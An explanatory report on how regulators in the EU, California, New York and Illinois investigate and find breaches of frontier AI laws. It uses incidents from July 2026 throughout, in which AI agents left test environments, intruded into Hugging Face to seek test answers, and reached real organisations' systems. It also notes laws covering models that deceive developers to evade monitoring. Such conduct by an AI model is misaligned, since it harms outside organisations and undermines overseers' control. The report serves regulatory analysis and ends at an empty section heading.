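# How regulators establish and enforce non-compliance findings against frontier AI developers

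## Which duties bind frontier developers, and who can find a breach

A non-compliance finding is a formal conclusion, by a regulator or a court, that a company has broken a legal duty. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws written specifically for them began to apply only in 2025. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a narrower law aimed at catastrophic risk. By 4 December 2026 no regulator or court had announced a finding under any of these four laws, so most claims about such findings rest on the legal texts and on older fields of regulation.

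News coverage often confuses a finding of non-compliance with the steps that come before it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, was planning in early December to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

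At that point there was at most an allegation. Anyone can allege a breach, including a rival or an employee, and an allegation has no legal effect of its own. A request for information is a formal written demand for documents or answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes it as a preliminary tool that regulators use before formal proceedings. Opening proceedings makes the investigation official, but the Commission can still close the case for lack of grounds. Once there is a finding, a sanction may follow, usually a fine or an order to change something.

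Unlike a finding of breach, a designation puts a company or product in a legal category and does not require wrongdoing. When the Commission designates a model as one "with systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models, the company behind it takes on extra duties without having broken any.

Interim measures are harder to classify because they could hurt a company more than a fine yet leave open whether it broke the law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for these cases, allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. This requires urgency, a risk of serious damage, and a "prima facie finding", meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first inspection.

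### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, roughly the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. Article 53 sets the broader of two tiers of duties. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model for regulators and for the downstream companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Under certain conditions, providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025).

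Article 55 adds the safety duties, which matter most for frontier developers. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the risks the Commission has in mind include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

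The amount of computation used to train a model largely determines which tier it falls into. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the thresholds as more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of training) for a general-purpose model and more than 10²⁵ for one that may carry systemic risk. Neither threshold depends on the size of the company.

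The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A regulator looking at an older model therefore has to check its release date first. The EU has also postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later. The Act as a whole is not on hold, though the postponement has caused some confusion about this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the postponement was still under negotiation, that it does not directly affect the powers over model providers.

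Those powers belong to the Commission, which uses them through its AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines. National authorities police most other AI systems, although the AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model. The office is not large for the job. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 staff, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

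### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws share most of their wording. Each defines a "frontier developer" as someone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

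California came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and limit that risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

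Only large frontier developers face civil penalties under California's SB 53. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold and never publishes its transparency report has broken the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty against it under the act.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators passed a first version in 2025, then rewrote it to match California's law more closely (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Some differences remain. Under the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A detailed document contains more promises that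 a company can break. New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with that office, naming its owners and contacts, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state disclosure requirement and whistleblower protections start on that date, and the safety framework and audit requirements start a year later. The statute itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets no later start date for the duties to report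 incidents and publish transparency reports, so on a plain reading they also begin in 2027.

The Illinois law's main novelty is its audit requirement. Each year a large developer must hire an independent third party to examine its compliance. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation. The Attorney General might use an adverse audit as evidence, but the auditor's opinion would not amount to a non-compliance finding.

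### Who makes the finding

The European and American laws impose broadly similar duties on developers, but differ much more in who can decide that a developer has breached them.

In the EU, the Commission both investigates and decides. It opens the case, sends the company its preliminary findings (a provisional statement of the breach), considers the reply, and can then conclude that the company broke the AI Act and fine it. A court becomes involved only if the company challenges the decision. The Digital Services Act provides for a stand-alone non-compliance decision against online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for model providers. Under the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July 2026, proceedings end either in closure or in a decision under Article 101, the article on fines. As the texts stand, a finding against a frontier developer would therefore be made as the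 reasoning for a fine. The Commission can also use its other powers, including the power to request changes to a model, before it opens proceedings, so a company might change its model under pressure from the Commission without any formal finding that it broke the Act.

An American attorney general has no equivalent power to declare a breach. In California, only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, and must sue to do so. The same is true of the main penalties in New York and Illinois. The complaint that opens such a suit is an allegation, even if it is long and quotes the company's internal messages. The court makes the finding, normally after the state has shown that its account is more likely true than not. If the two sides settle first, the court may never make a finding.

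Each design has a drawback. The Commission both investigates and judges the same case, so its procedure gives the company a right to see the evidence and answer it. Under the American arrangement, an independent judge decides whether there was a breach, but a state legal office has to prove what happened inside a technical system that a very well-funded defendant built. The drafting suggests that formal findings should be easier to reach in the EU than in California, and easier to challenge afterwards.

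The one exception to the American pattern is that in New York and Illinois, the state agency that receives the disclosure statements can itself penalise a large developer, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file one or for filing false information. The penalties are small, but the first finding under an American frontier law may well concern a missing disclosure statement.

Members of the public cannot bring these cases. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, and California leaves the penalty to its Attorney General. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that California does let employees who work on safety risks sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation.

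### How a company's own document comes to bind it

Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. California's legislators then made this a duty for large developers and listed ten topics that a framework must address, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the company's response when a model crosses one, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The law also requires these developers to comply with their own frameworks, and failure to do so is one of the grounds for a civil penalty.

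Under SB 53, a company must follow its own framework, even where the framework promises something the law doesn't otherwise require. For example, if a company's framework promises an outside evaluation before the release of any model above a certain capability level, the company breaks the law by releasing such a model without one. A competitor that had not promised the evaluation could lawfully release a similar model without it.

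Companies may learn to promise little. The ten required topics limit this somewhat, since a framework that skips one violates the law. A company can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The California Legislature did not set a level of risk that every developer must stay below, so the strictness of the duty depends largely on what each company promises.

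In Europe, the corresponding document is a framework written under the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025. Providers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter write the framework and a report on each model, and send both to the AI Office. Soares reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. The Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain how else they intend to comply.

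The AI Act's legal duties are in Articles 53 and 55, so breaking the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act. A company's framework serves mainly as evidence of whether it has met those duties, whereas in California the framework is itself a source of the duty. However, the European Commission can accept commitments from a provider and make them binding by decision, and it can reopen a closed case if the provider does not keep them.

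### Older laws and other countries

The frontier laws add to developers' duties under general law, and the American statutes make this explicit. A developer that exaggerates a model's safety could therefore face a consumer protection case over the same statement that breaches SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, either before its own administrative judge or in federal court. State attorneys general enforce similar statutes, mostly by suing.

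In Europe, data protection authorities can make findings and impose fines themselves under the General Data Protection Regulation. They acted against frontier developers well before the AI Act applied to them. Italy's authority, for example, ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, so it applies to a model once a platform builds it in. According to Help Net Security, the Commission used that law in January 2026 to open a formal investigation into X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared on the platform.

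South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a company, order it to correct a breach and impose an administrative fine, so the Korean design is closer to the EU's than to California's. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it starts imposing fines.

China has regulated public generative AI services through interim measures since August 2023. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend a service without first going to court.

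### From first sign to appeal

The details vary by regime, but a contested case runs roughly as follows:

1. The regulator learns of a possible breach.
2. It gathers evidence from the developer.
3. It judges whether the facts fit a legal duty, and whether to seek an informal fix.
4. The Commission opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings, or an attorney general sues.
5. The company contests the case, offers commitments or settles.
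6. The Commission or the court makes a finding, or ends the case without one.
7. The decision-maker sets any fine or orders changes.
8. The company appeals or complies, and the regulator checks what it does next.

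## How a regulator learns of a possible breach

Most of what a regulator knows about a frontier model comes from the company that built it, through legally required reports or public statements. Employees, business customers and outside researchers supply some of the rest, as will independent auditors in Illinois from 2028. The biggest weakness is that the developer is usually the first to decide whether an event is reportable. In July 2026, several serious events became public, although no frontier law required a report to California, the only state whose law was already in force.

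### The incidents of July 2026

The first public sign of the incident came from a victim, Hugging Face. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure and attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could hack, including one it never meant to release. The models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

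OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It reports that the agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, that OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that investigators connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July. It also reports, as the July announcement had not, that in late May a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. The people who led a security response on 5 July did not understand how significant the agents' actions were, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. A regulator relying on the July announcement would have missed the late May warning, which was the earliest.

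Accounts differ on who noticed what. OpenAI's July announcement credited its security team with discovering the activity. A letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general said that OpenAI identified its own models as the cause only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. Both may be true, but Hugging Face published its disclosure three days before OpenAI's alert.

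Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing records of past tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began the review on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's news, and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. The test environments should have had no internet connection, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about this. In the most serious case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

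Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident happened in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing. For about three months, then, the only evidence was in test records that nobody had read closely.

Neither company's July announcement mentions a report to a regulator. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told a state hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days, and that none of these events triggered California's law.

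### Incident reports and their deadlines

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds. Two require death or bodily injury, from either a loss of control or tampering with model weights. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage fits none of these three. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer, and the developer is the first to judge whether the deception raised the risk enough to count.

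Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047.

The deadlines differ more than the definitions do:

| Rules | Deadline for first report | What starts the clock | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident | Cal OES |
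| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2027 | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | The AI Office |

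All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case, the developer must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

In Europe, the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that signed its safety and security chapter. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The five-day category appears closest to what happened in July, and the American laws have no equivalent. It is harder to say whether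 that category legally covers a model still in testing.

SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident, but the law does not define "discovering" or say whose knowledge counts. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". Under that version, a report on Anthropic's April incident would have been overdue before anyone at the company knew about it.

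If the duty had applied to OpenAI, its deadline could have varied by weeks depending on when it was judged to have discovered the incident. If the incident began with the unauthorised internet access that a team saw in late May, the 15 days would have run out by mid-June, about a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered the incident only when investigators made the connection on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August.

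New York's wording is tighter. Under the New York State Legislature's text, the 72-hour reporting period can start once the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the same test in Illinois. But the developer still has to learn the facts, so one that never reads its test records may never trigger the deadline, while a more careful competitor would have to report within 72 hours.

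OpenAI proposed a partial remedy in August, when it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, that the change could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that cannot afford the monitoring, but he also thought it might be necessary. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the proposal seems to address the right problem, because a reporting duty is of little use if developers don't have to look for the conduct they must report.

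A report can also go to an agency that has no power to seek a penalty. California developers report to Cal OES, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The New York office that receives reports must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Illinois requires developers to report to both the receiving agency and the Attorney General.

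All three states can designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for their own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California could designate a rule under which it receives no reports directly.

In California and New York, members of the public can also report incidents. Officials "may" review these reports, whereas they must review those from developers. The form asks why the incident qualifies, which an outsider will often be unable to explain.

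### Summaries of risk from internal use

The models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. The state laws cover risks of this kind by requiring large developers to send regular summaries. SB 53 requires a summary every three months of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer may set "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, and Cal OES does not have to agree. In New York, a developer must request a different schedule and get the state office's approval. Illinois also sets three months as the default and allows another reasonable schedule.

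These summaries could alert a regulator to a danger before anyone is hurt, which incident reports mostly cannot. However, the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and might leave out its cybersecurity tests if it did not regard them as a source of catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not define "internal use", so a company could argue that testing a model does not count as using it. A developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it might then be breaking its own safety framework.

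Outsiders cannot check the summaries, because developers send them confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page and state public records law does not cover them. From January 2027 Cal OES must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but with anonymised and aggregated information.

### Employees and other insiders

An employee can tell a regulator about something the company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed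 to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who trains models and notices a problem may well not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a violation, but it helps less when a danger breaks no law, and SB 53 leaves many dangers lawful.

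Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. A company might therefore fix a problem without any regulator hearing of it. The channel also creates a dated record of what the company knew, which could matter in a dispute over when it "discovered" an incident.

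New York's final law contains no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Europe's channel is open to a wider group than California's. Anyone with a professional connection to a model provider, including contractors, can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. They can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox.

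Insiders still have to recognise the importance of what they see and get it to the right people, as OpenAI's missed warning from May suggests.

### Complaints, public statements and outside watchdogs

The AI Office has two other channels, and neither is anonymous. The general complaints tool is open to any person or organisation, but it covers AI systems under the office's authority and excludes the duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55. Complaints about those duties go through a separate channel for downstream providers. A company using it must explain why it qualifies, set out a reasoned case, attach evidence where it can, and email a signed form to the office.

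A member of the public who suspects that a frontier developer skipped a risk evaluation has no dedicated form for reporting it. Downstream companies have one, and they are well placed to notice missing documentation. But they are much less likely to know what happened during a developer's internal tests, and some will hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. The AI Act also allows a panel of independent scientific experts to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level.

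Outside watchdogs work mostly from what companies publish. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine leading AI companies twice a year, recently warned that many were quietly retreating from their safety commitments. These reviews are more useful now that SB 53 makes large developers' frameworks binding. A watchdog can spot a missing report or a dropped promise, but it has much more trouble telling whether a company kept a promise about its internal testing. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

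Public statements can be enough to start official action. In a letter dated 3 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They relied on press coverage and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois did not sign the letter.

Voluntary disclosure is somewhat risky for a developer. It can prompt an investigation, and it could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that keeps quiet about an event it isn't required to report avoids both risks, at least until a victim or journalist finds out.

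### Independent audits

Illinois will require annual audits from 1 January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. If the auditor finds deviations, the audit report must recommend improvements. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

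Law firms disagree about whether the state receives the report automatically. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the report to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Crowell & Moring describes a public "high-level summary" and says the report itself goes to those two bodies on request. If Crowell & Moring is right, officials would have to request the report to see the details, either because they suspected something or because they routinely asked every developer.

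According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting after a delay to let the young AI auditing industry grow. The enacted law requires only that developers describe how they use third parties. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois may accept an equivalent federal audit requirement in place of its own.

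Of these routine checks, only an audit has an outsider examine a developer's compliance whether or not anyone has raised an alarm. But audits happen once a year, and an auditor will probably sample a company's records rather than read them all. A sample could miss rare incidents such as Anthropic's three, which involved six test runs out of more than 141,000.

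## Gathering evidence from the developer

A regulator that suspects a breach usually has to get the evidence from the developer, which holds the test records, the internal messages and the model itself. The regulator can ask informally, send a formal request for information, issue a subpoena, or test the model. By 4 December 2026, the European Commission had made informal and formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and California had served a subpoena on OpenAI. The Commission had apparently not yet used its power to test a model, the strongest of the four tools.

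### Informal dialogue

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues fall short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These dialogues began in the year before August 2026, when the office could not yet compel anyone to answer. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the office's approach in that period very cooperative. This is an industry view, since Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU.

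The AI Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before the office demands information or access to a model. When the office is seeking access, the dialogue can cover the company's internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risk. These talks help the office decide what to ask for, since officials will struggle to name test records in a formal request if they don't know which ones the company keeps.

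But the company decides how much to share. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that officials had also met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to its models, according to CNA's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*. Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried them. Regnier responded that once the Commission's powers began in August, it would make sure it got access if it needed it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

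Informal contact worked better in July. According to Euronext, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before going public. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

### Requests for information

The Commission's basic formal tool is Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel that advises the AI Office can also prompt a request if it shows why it needs the information.

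Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but under the European Commission's *Article 91* the company remains fully responsible for what they send.

Under Article 91, providers of general-purpose models "shall supply" the information the Commission requests, and ignoring a request can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission headed its first letters "Simple request for information", which could suggest that answering is optional. Mondaq explains that for certain AI systems under the office's supervision, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer, but Article 91 contains no such exception for providers of general-purpose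 models.

It is less clear whether the Commission can question a developer's employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations. The interview power described by Mondaq applies to inspections of AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. Articles 91 and 92 mention neither interviews nor inspections of premises. The office might therefore be able to interview the people who built a company's chatbot but have to rely on written questions about an unreleased model the company was testing. This gap would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where much depends on what particular employees understood in May and July.

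### The first requests under the AI Act

The Commission sent its first requests in late August, in two sets. The safety requests covered how companies protect their models, whether they use independent outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The other requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the missing summaries and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules.

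Published accounts disagree about the date of the requests. Mätzler gives 24 August, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*, but Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the mistake.

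Sources also disagree on the number of recipients. Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, but TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Regnier giving "more than 30" as the total for copyright and safety combined. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures roughly add up to Regnier's total, so the copyright questions probably went to about 20 companies.

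The Commission at first refused to name the recipients, saying that these were only simple requests and that it was still talking to everyone. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Wright reports that Google DeepMind also received a request, and that the questions covered how the companies test for cybersecurity risks, what stops a model from taking unsanctioned actions, and what they do when a model breaks out of its test environment.

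The two sets call for different amounts of trust. Anyone can check whether a company has published a training-data summary. The Irish research lab AIAL did so in the first week of August, and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models lacked one, not counting older models that have until 2027 to publish one. The office could have drawn up much of its list the same way. Answers about a company's internal security are hard for outsiders to check, and the office may not know when one leaves something out.

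Virkkunen said that the Commission also sent companies guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation. A provider that received the guidance and still ran a superficial evaluation would have trouble arguing later that it did not know what the office expected.

### Questions about the July incidents

The Commission's August requests were mainly about general practice, but in the autumn it turned to the incidents themselves. On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the scientific panel and spoke about agents that had escaped the control of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

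The Commission next contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches, but the date is uncertain. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said this happened in October. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. The Commission may have first approached the companies in October, or Bloomberg's sources may have misremembered the month. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company and says that the replies arrived on 24 November. If those replies answered the November questions, the companies took 18 days to respond.

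Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that both companies had filed incident reports as the AI Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

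*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

If a company doesn't know what its agents did, a request for information may not help much. Anthropic found its three incidents only by reviewing old test records, and an answer written before that review could have been sincere but wrong. The threat of a fine for an incomplete answer gives companies some reason to search first. Requests would work better if the Commission specified which records companies must search, and the wording of Article 91 seems broad enough to allow that.

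A company might also object that the questions fall outside the law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The dispute affects what evidence the Commission can request, because it may ask only for what it needs to assess compliance with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied anyway, and refusing in order to test the argument would have been risky.

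The Commission was still assessing the replies on 4 December, when Bloomberg reported the plan to open formal proceedings. Opening them would affect the companies' legal position more than the Commission's ability to gather evidence, since it can already use its investigative powers.

### Subpoenas and civil investigative demands

American authorities need evidence that can prove their case in court. A state attorney general can often issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, long before deciding whether to sue. The Federal Trade Commission can issue a similar order, called a civil investigative demand, for documents, written answers or testimony. If the company refuses, the authority has to ask a judge to enforce the demand, and the judge may narrow it. In the EU, the Commission can fine the company without going to court first, and the company can then appeal.

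California's investigation is the most advanced of those that American authorities have made public. In September, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on 1 October he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice describes the subpoena as one step in a wider inquiry that also covers other security incidents and dangers linked to OpenAI's models. The department also asked the public for information about the Hugging Face incident or similar ones.

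The announcement does not identify a law that OpenAI may have broken. Bonta said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, whether in testing or in use. SB 53 imposes no such general duty, and state officials had already said the hack fell below its reporting threshold. The investigation could still find a breach of SB 53, for instance if OpenAI's records show that it departed from its own safety framework. Otherwise, California would probably have to rely on older laws.

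At the federal level, the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. It opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In a consumer protection case, the most useful evidence may be any difference between what the companies told customers about safety and what their own staff found.

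Subpoenas are especially good for this purpose because they can obtain messages and logs that employees wrote for each other, whereas lawyers prepare the replies to a regulator's list of questions. In OpenAI's case, these records could show what the team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May told colleagues, and why the people handling the July security response missed its importance. The Commission could ask for the same material under Article 91, but its known questions have so far been mostly about counts, locations and current practice.

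### Evaluating the model

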